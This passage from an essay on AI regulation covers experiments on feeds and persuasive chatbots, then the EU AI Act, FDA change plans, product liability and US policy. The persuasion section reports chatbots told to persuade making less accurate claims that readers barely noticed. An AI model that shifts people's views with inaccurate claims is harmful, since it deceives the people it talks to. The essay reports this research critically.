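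All these trials are short compared with the years that people spend on social media. Over that time, effects could build up if people keep following new accounts, or fade as people get used to the feed. The trials also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians and newspapers would start writing for the new ranking, a feedback loop that a small trial cannot create. The trials also can't include people who never use the platform, even if its users' votes affect them.

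### Chatbots that argue

Unlike a feed, which selects from what other people wrote, a chatbot can write an argument for one reader and answer her objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which also appeared in *Science*. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

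Personal information about the user added less than one point to persuasion, which somewhat eases the concern about arguments tailored to a person's weaknesses. Making many checkable claims persuaded people most, but accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

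In the later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). But when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

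These numbers measure opinion on one issue minutes after a one-sided argument about it, so they aren't directly comparable with the much smaller numbers for feeds. The participants were paid, and people at home may not sit through fifteen minutes of political debate with a machine. The researchers had also told the models to persuade, which chatbots ordinarily are not told to do. The experiments therefore show what a company or a campaign could do if it gave such instructions, but they provide little evidence about how chatbots are affecting public opinion now. The effect of one conversation mostly wears off, but nobody has yet tested the effect of a slight slant that a person meets every day for a year.

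### What the polls measure

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Jason Lange's Reuters article *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September 2026, in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. More respondents thought slowing AI development would be good (55 percent) than bad (13 percent). The poll questioned 1,277 adults online and had a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

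Other polls also find majority support for more regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74 percent), independents (56 percent) and Republicans (61 percent) wanted more. The level of support depends on the question asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 percent support for independent safety standards, and MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

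None of this is evidence that AI is doing harm. People can be wrong about what is happening around them. In most years since the early 1990s, most Americans have told Gallup that crime was rising, although it was falling for much of that time. In the September poll, 69 percent of people had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Their worry may therefore repeat what company leaders said, so it is a poor independent check on whether those leaders are right. A user who can't tell whether one answer is safe can't measure the combined effect of billions of answers, so a poll that found everyone content would not show that AI was safe either.

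The polls matter in other ways, because voters may reasonably choose caution before anyone has proved harm, and because on Abiri's view of legitimacy, widespread distrust is itself a problem. But "more regulation" could mean heavier damages, tests before release or a ban, so the polls can't settle which to adopt.

### Influence, speech and the state

Newspapers and books also influence millions of people, and free countries do not make publishers prove that their influence is good. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated in 2007 that the arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000, but few people would conclude that the channel should have needed a licence for its opinions. If influence alone justified control, governments could control any widely read book or newspaper.

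Control of persuasive systems would also give officials power over speech, and the experiments show how hard that power would be to use fairly. A regulator that wanted to correct the rightward push that Gauthier and colleagues found on X would first have to decide what political balance is fair, and whichever party held office would have an interest in the answer. The list of hostile content in the reranking study includes opposition to bipartisanship, which many people would call a legitimate opinion, and biased evaluation of politicised facts, which somebody has to judge. A ministry with the same tool might be less careful than the researchers, who removed no posts because "there might be censorship concerns", as one of them, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University.

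In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices merely to get a better balance of views. The Court did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that simply responds to how its users behave.

This objection is strong against rules about what a feed or a chatbot may say, but much weaker against most of the rules discussed so far. Testing whether hiring software wrongly rejects people, or whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about drugs, doesn't require an official to choose between political opinions. The objection therefore barely weakens the case for regulation based on shared errors.

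Political influence is also harder for outsiders to detect in feeds and chatbots than in newspapers. All of a newspaper's readers see the same page, so a rival can quote it and reply. But a feed shows each user something different and chatbot conversations are private, so a slant could affect millions of people without any outsider having seen enough to object. This is a reason to make the influence visible, which a law can do without deciding whose influence is too great. Whichever side benefited, the law could require the largest companies to keep records of major changes to their ranking, disclose any instructions to favour a candidate or sponsor, and let outside researchers run experiments like those on X.

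Giving users a choice of feed would also avoid judging opinions, but the X results suggest the timing matters. About three quarters of the users had been on the algorithmic feed, the default, and turning it off later didn't measurably change their views. A choice at sign-up would probably do more than a switch that people find years later.

Even duties like these can be abused. A government that dislikes a company's feed could demand records repeatedly until the company changed the feed to be left alone. Independent researchers are safer recipients than a ministry, and Navigator Research found that Americans most trust experts outside both government and the AI industry to regulate AI. Companies would still need the right to challenge a demand in court.

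## How current laws treat systems that are opaque and keep changing

In its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government defined AI by adaptivity and autonomy, two features that it thought made AI hard to regulate. Adaptivity makes it difficult to explain a system's results, and autonomy makes it difficult to say who is responsible for them.

Under the white paper's definition, a system is adaptive if it learned its patterns from data, even if it learned only once. Epic's first sepsis model would qualify, although its coefficients never changed. The definition draws regulators' attention to opacity, but it doesn't distinguish a system that will stay the same from one that its maker replaces every month.

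The white paper created no new legal duties. The government asked existing regulators to use the powers they already had to apply five principles, including safety, transparency and a way to contest decisions. Those powers differ greatly. The medicines regulator can keep a diagnostic program off the market, while recruitment software needs no approval. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to legislate for the most powerful models but had introduced no such bill when it published a plan for outside assessment in September 2025.

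That plan, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), is meant to improve the assessors rather than regulate the systems. More than 500 companies already offered AI assurance in Britain, but buyers could not easily tell which were good. The department considered certifying individual assessors, certifying their procedures, or accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was too young for the other two. A certified procedure would also be slow to update. In a comparable scheme for security products, certification took six months to a year on average, and new kinds of AI model appear faster than that.

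The roadmap notes that assessors need to know how a maker monitors and updates its system, and that companies often won't tell them. The government promised to work out what information assessors need, explore ways of getting it to them, and provide £11 million for new assessment methods, but it did not promise a right of access. The plan doesn't require companies to hire assessors, so even if the profession becomes better trained, the patient with the painkiller could still have no report on her chatbot. A note on the government's website now says the roadmap dates from Keir Starmer's government, which ended in 2026, so it may not describe current policy.

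### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's definition of AI also mentions adaptation, but only as something a system "may exhibit" after deployment, so it includes systems that never change after release. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the 2026 amendments kept this wording.

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives opacity as a reason for having the law, because opacity can hide unfair treatment. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort CVs or score loan applicants. Makers must document, test and monitor these systems, but the Act doesn't ban opaque models or require readable ones. Article 86 lets some people ask for an explanation of a decision.

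The maker of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, a process called conformity assessment. Makers of hiring and credit systems do this assessment themselves. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already need an outside assessment. Authorities can demand the maker's documents later, but a rejected borrower must at first rely on the maker's assessment of its own system.

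The patient's chatbot probably isn't high-risk under the Act, which defines a system's intended purpose as whatever its maker states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A firm that sold the chatbot as an adviser on medicines might have to treat it as a medical device, but one selling a general assistant generally would not, even if millions of people ask it about their medicines. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and those with the most capable models must test for large-scale risks and report serious incidents, but none of these duties requires them to show that the chatbot's answers about painkillers are correct.

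### When an update needs a new assessment

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the maker did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Suppose a company sells banks a credit model. Its original assessment covers a plan to retrain the model every three months on recent loans, using the same facts about each borrower, and to release a new version only if the error rate stays below 5 percent in every age group. A retrained version that meets these conditions needs no new assessment. The company does need a new assessment if it adds borrowers' locations, which it had not planned to do, and errors among people over 60 rise so far that the model no longer meets the Act's accuracy requirement.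 It also needs one if it adapts the model to screen job applicants, however well the model works, because that is a new purpose.

The Act has a rule for models that keep learning in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the maker determined them in advance and described them in its technical documents. The maker must also tell the businesses that use the system about these planned changes. A bank would therefore know that the credit model was going to change, but its customers might not.

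Approval in advance is a sensible way to avoid a new assessment every quarter, but the maker usually decides whether a change is substantial. It can't know whether an update affects accuracy without testing it, so a company that tests carelessly is less likely to discover that it needs an assessment. The definition also refers to "a change" without specifying how to treat ten small changes that together have a large effect. Ferrario and Hatherley's proposal to measure the total change since release would deal with that more clearly.

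Under this rule, a change in the world does not count as a modification. If a recession makes the credit model unreliable, the rule requires no new assessment because the maker has changed nothing.

The Act gives some companies a reason not to improve their systems. It generally exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Public authorities, however, must bring their systems into compliance by 2030. A company with an old, mediocre hiring model could avoid the new duties for years by leaving it as it is. The exemption spares businesses from having to rebuild products they sold lawfully, but it also lets models stay in use as they go out of date.

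### Logs, monitoring and feedback loops

A system can go wrong even without a substantial modification, so the Act also requires makers to monitor their systems in use. High-risk systems must automatically record events so that people can later trace what happened and notice new risks. The maker and the business using the system must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

A good log could record which version of a hiring model scored an applicant and what information the model received, but not why it gave that score. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. If an applicant learns a year later that the model had a fault, the record of her case may be gone, unless another law required somebody to keep it.

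The Act also requires makers to carry out post-market monitoring. According to the law firm CMS, they must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, check that it still meets the requirements, and, where relevant, consider how it interacts with other AI systems. This monitoring should detect a recession's effect on the credit model. A maker could check random samples of recent results, which would work well, or count complaints, which would work poorly.

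A maker that finds a probable link between its system and a serious incident must tell the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by a hiring model could therefore count, but someone would have to notice it before the maker could report it.

The European Commission's *Article 15* contains the Act's rule on feedback loops, which requires makers of systems that continue to learn after release to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Makers must also take measures against any loops that remain. The article also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lives and their instructions to state how accurate they are.

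The rule covers only part of the problem. It applies to the bank whose high interest rates cause half of the defaults it predicts, provided the bank's model learns from each new loan. But if the maker retrains the model once a year and releases each version separately, the maker could argue that the model does not "continue to learn", although the effect on borrowers would be much the same. The bank could also argue that the model's outputs aren't biased, since its predictions match the defaults on average. To show that they are biased, a regulator would need something like the experiment with loans on ordinary terms.

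The 2026 amendment that Raposo praised deals with opacity more directly. It bans AI designed to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the ban also covers other systems if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the maker lacks reasonable safeguards. Makers must respond when users find ways around those safeguards. An inspector can investigate much of this without understanding the model, by trying to make the material, and the maker's duty continues as the model and users' workarounds change. But few harms are so easy to recognise from an output. An inspector who saw one rejected loan application could not tell whether the rejection was fair.

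### Later deadlines and missing standards

Most of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The same regulation, which the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new timetable:

| Date | What begins to apply |
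|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's general rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

Standards matter because the Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without giving a number. A maker that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the matching requirement. If there is no standard to follow, the maker has to work out what "appropriate" means, and the authorities may disagree.

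The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, agreed in 2023 to write standards for the EU AI Act and missed their first deadline, April 2025. A presentation on the Council of the EU's website gives the next deadline as August 2026, which they also missed for most of the standards. By October 2026, only EN 18286, which describes how a company should manage the quality of its work on AI, had official status. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect on 14 October, after the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

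EN 18286 is a quality management standard that gives companies a structure for keeping documents and controlling changes during a system's life, which should help them handle updates. But a company can follow a careful procedure and still produce an inaccurate model, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims too much when it says the standard "changes everything". Standards on matters such as risk management and cybersecurity have to cover the rest.

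Companies may have little time to prepare their logs and monitoring plans. CEN-CENELEC's standard for logs, *prEN 18229-1*, has been out for comment since May 2026, and the standards bodies plan to publish the final version on 30 May 2027. Companies would then have about six months to build logs that meet it. According to the legal guide *Article 72*, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, three months before makers need them.

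Outsiders also find it hard to follow how the standards are made. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the process more transparent. She has a good case, because if "appropriate" accuracy comes to mean whatever a standard requires, the people who write the standard are making part of the law.

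### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration requires a more demanding form of advance approval. A medical device maker must normally return to the agency before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves as it sees more data, this rule could mean a new application for every important retraining, so a maker might prefer to leave a known weakness unfixed.

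In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts. The first lists the intended changes. The second describes how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the software, including the results a new version must achieve. The third weighs the risks and benefits of the changes, both individually and together.

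One example the FDA has used is intensive-care software that monitors a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Suppose that in tests the software detects 900 of 1,000 unstable episodes and also gives 4,000 false alarms. The maker wants fewer false alarms, because nurses start to ignore a monitor when most of its alarms are false. The FDA approves a plan that lets the maker retrain the software for this purpose, as long as each new version still detects at least 900 of 1,000 episodes in a fresh test.

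A year later, a retrained version catches 905 episodes and gives 3,000 false alarms. The maker records the results, tells hospitals what has changed and installs the new version. It does not have to apply to the FDA again.

The engineers then discover that the software can often predict instability 15 minutes before it starts. They can't sell this as an early warning under the existing plan, because the FDA approved the device only to detect instability. Nurses would be responding to warnings about patients who still looked stable, and a false alarm might lead them to give an unnecessary drug. The original tests provide little evidence about that risk, so the maker has to apply again with new evidence. This resembles London's rule that a hospital should test a system for the exact decision it plans to use it for.

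The plan protects patients only if its tests are hard to pass by luck. Suppose that a version slightly worse than the original has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the maker tests ten such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

A careful plan would therefore limit the number of attempts, or require a passing version to pass again on new cases. Reusing the same 1,000 episodes would be worse, because the engineers would gradually fit the software to the test.

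The FDA reviews a maker's plan for changing its system in advance, but it does not normally review each update before release. It relies on the maker to keep honest records, which its inspectors can later read. That still gives patients more protection than the EU's rules give people applying for jobs or credit, where the maker assesses both the system and its own plan for changing it. Both schemes are mainly meant to keep reliability testing up to date, and neither depends on anyone being able to explain an output.

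### Suing over software that keeps learning

Approval rules do not compensate people whom a system has injured. Like the old rules, the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation for a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The new directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product.

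A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. In judging this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after its release. The old rules let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. That defence suits products that stay the same after sale much better than software that keeps changing. Under the new rules, a manufacturer can't use it if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a safety update, that was under its control.

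The directive also helps people who cannot show what went wrong inside a system. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the company discloses the evidence but the system's complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect, or its link to the injury, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to disprove the presumption. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works or why that makes her case hard to prove.

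This could change how much care companies take. In the earlier example, removing the risk cost $0.5 million, but the maker's expected liability was only $0.2 million because victims won one case in five. If the new rules raised their chance of winning to three in five, expected liability would rise to $0.6 million, and a company able to pay would save money by removing the risk. Nobody knows yet how much the rules will raise that chance.

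The patient might still lose, because bad advice from a chatbot may not count as a product defect. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, which gave one reader a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and unrelated to the paper it was printed on. The new directive also says that information is not a product. A chatbot company could rely on this. The patient could answer that faulty software, not a person at the company, produced the advice. The patient's argument seems better, because the directive would otherwise exclude much of the harm that conversational software can do, but no court has settled the question.

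The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not a lost job or loan. The Commission had proposed a separate AI liability law that would have made some other claims easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. An applicant rejected by a faulty hiring model must therefore rely on discrimination or data protection law.

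A company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given what scientists knew while the product was under the company's control. Member states may restrict this defence. The harder AI models are to understand, the more often companies may try it. Because the test is what anyone could have discovered, a company that never looked for the defect shouldn't be able to rely on its own ignorance.

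### Promises and state laws in the United States

The United States requires approval for medical devices but not for the most capable general AI models. Instead, President Trump and several company leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) names the leaders as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

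The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee consider the auditor's reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the standards include protection against unintended access to systems. Some companies were already doing some of this.

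Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he also expected the companies to police each other. Companies have a reason to complain about a rival that cuts corners, but they can't see each other's internal tests, and if all of them are cutting the same corner, none has much reason to complain.

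The accord carries no penalties of its own. But American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a regulator could in principle act against a firm that publicly promised an audit and never had one. Showing that a firm had broken a promise to keep its controls "robust" would be much harder. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

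The accord addresses opacity by having an auditor report on the company's controls to the company's own board, and users might never see the report. The promises also don't include another audit after a major update. The accord does suggest that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

Congress had not done that by early December. The Great American AI Act is a draft and has no legal force. Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026, which directs federal agencies. Such an order can't create new duties for companies unless an existing law gives the president that power, and the next president can cancel it.

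Some states have passed binding laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train the largest models. The biggest of these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered companies must publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by the biggest companies, which may be less than they would lose by delaying a release for a week.

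California has a rule about updates, but the company largely applies it to itself. Its published plan must say how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, and the public can at least compare that test with what the company does. Nobody has to approve the model, and an update that makes a chatbot slightly worse on drug questions would probably not count as a catastrophic risk. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. When the governor signed it in December 2025, it was due to apply from January 2027.

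These laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not repeal any of them, since only a court or Congress can override a state's law without the state's consent. If Congress replaced them with a weak national law, companies would have one set of rules, but users would lose the protection of the few binding duties that now exist for these models.

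### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Who checks | What they see | What triggers a new check | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK policy | Existing regulators, and assessors if a company hires them | Whatever existing law or the client allows | Nothing that applies to all AI | Depends on the law for that sector |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Usually the maker, with authorities able to investigate | The maker's documents, tests and logs | A substantial modification that the maker did not plan for | Correction, removal from the market, or a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
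| FDA change plans | The FDA approves the plan, and the maker tests each update | The device's evidence and plan first, the maker's records on inspection | A significant change outside the plan | The maker can't lawfully release the update, and the FDA can act against the device |
| EU product liability (products sold after 9 December 2026) | A court | Evidence from both sides, including what the court orders the company to disclose | A claim by an injured person | Compensation |
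| White House accord | The company and its outside auditor | Internal controls, with access left to the company and auditor | No update rule among the reported promises | No penalty under the accord |
| California's frontier AI law | The company, with the state able to enforce | Published plans and reports, and incident reports to the state | A new or substantially modified model | Up to $1 million per violation for the biggest companies |
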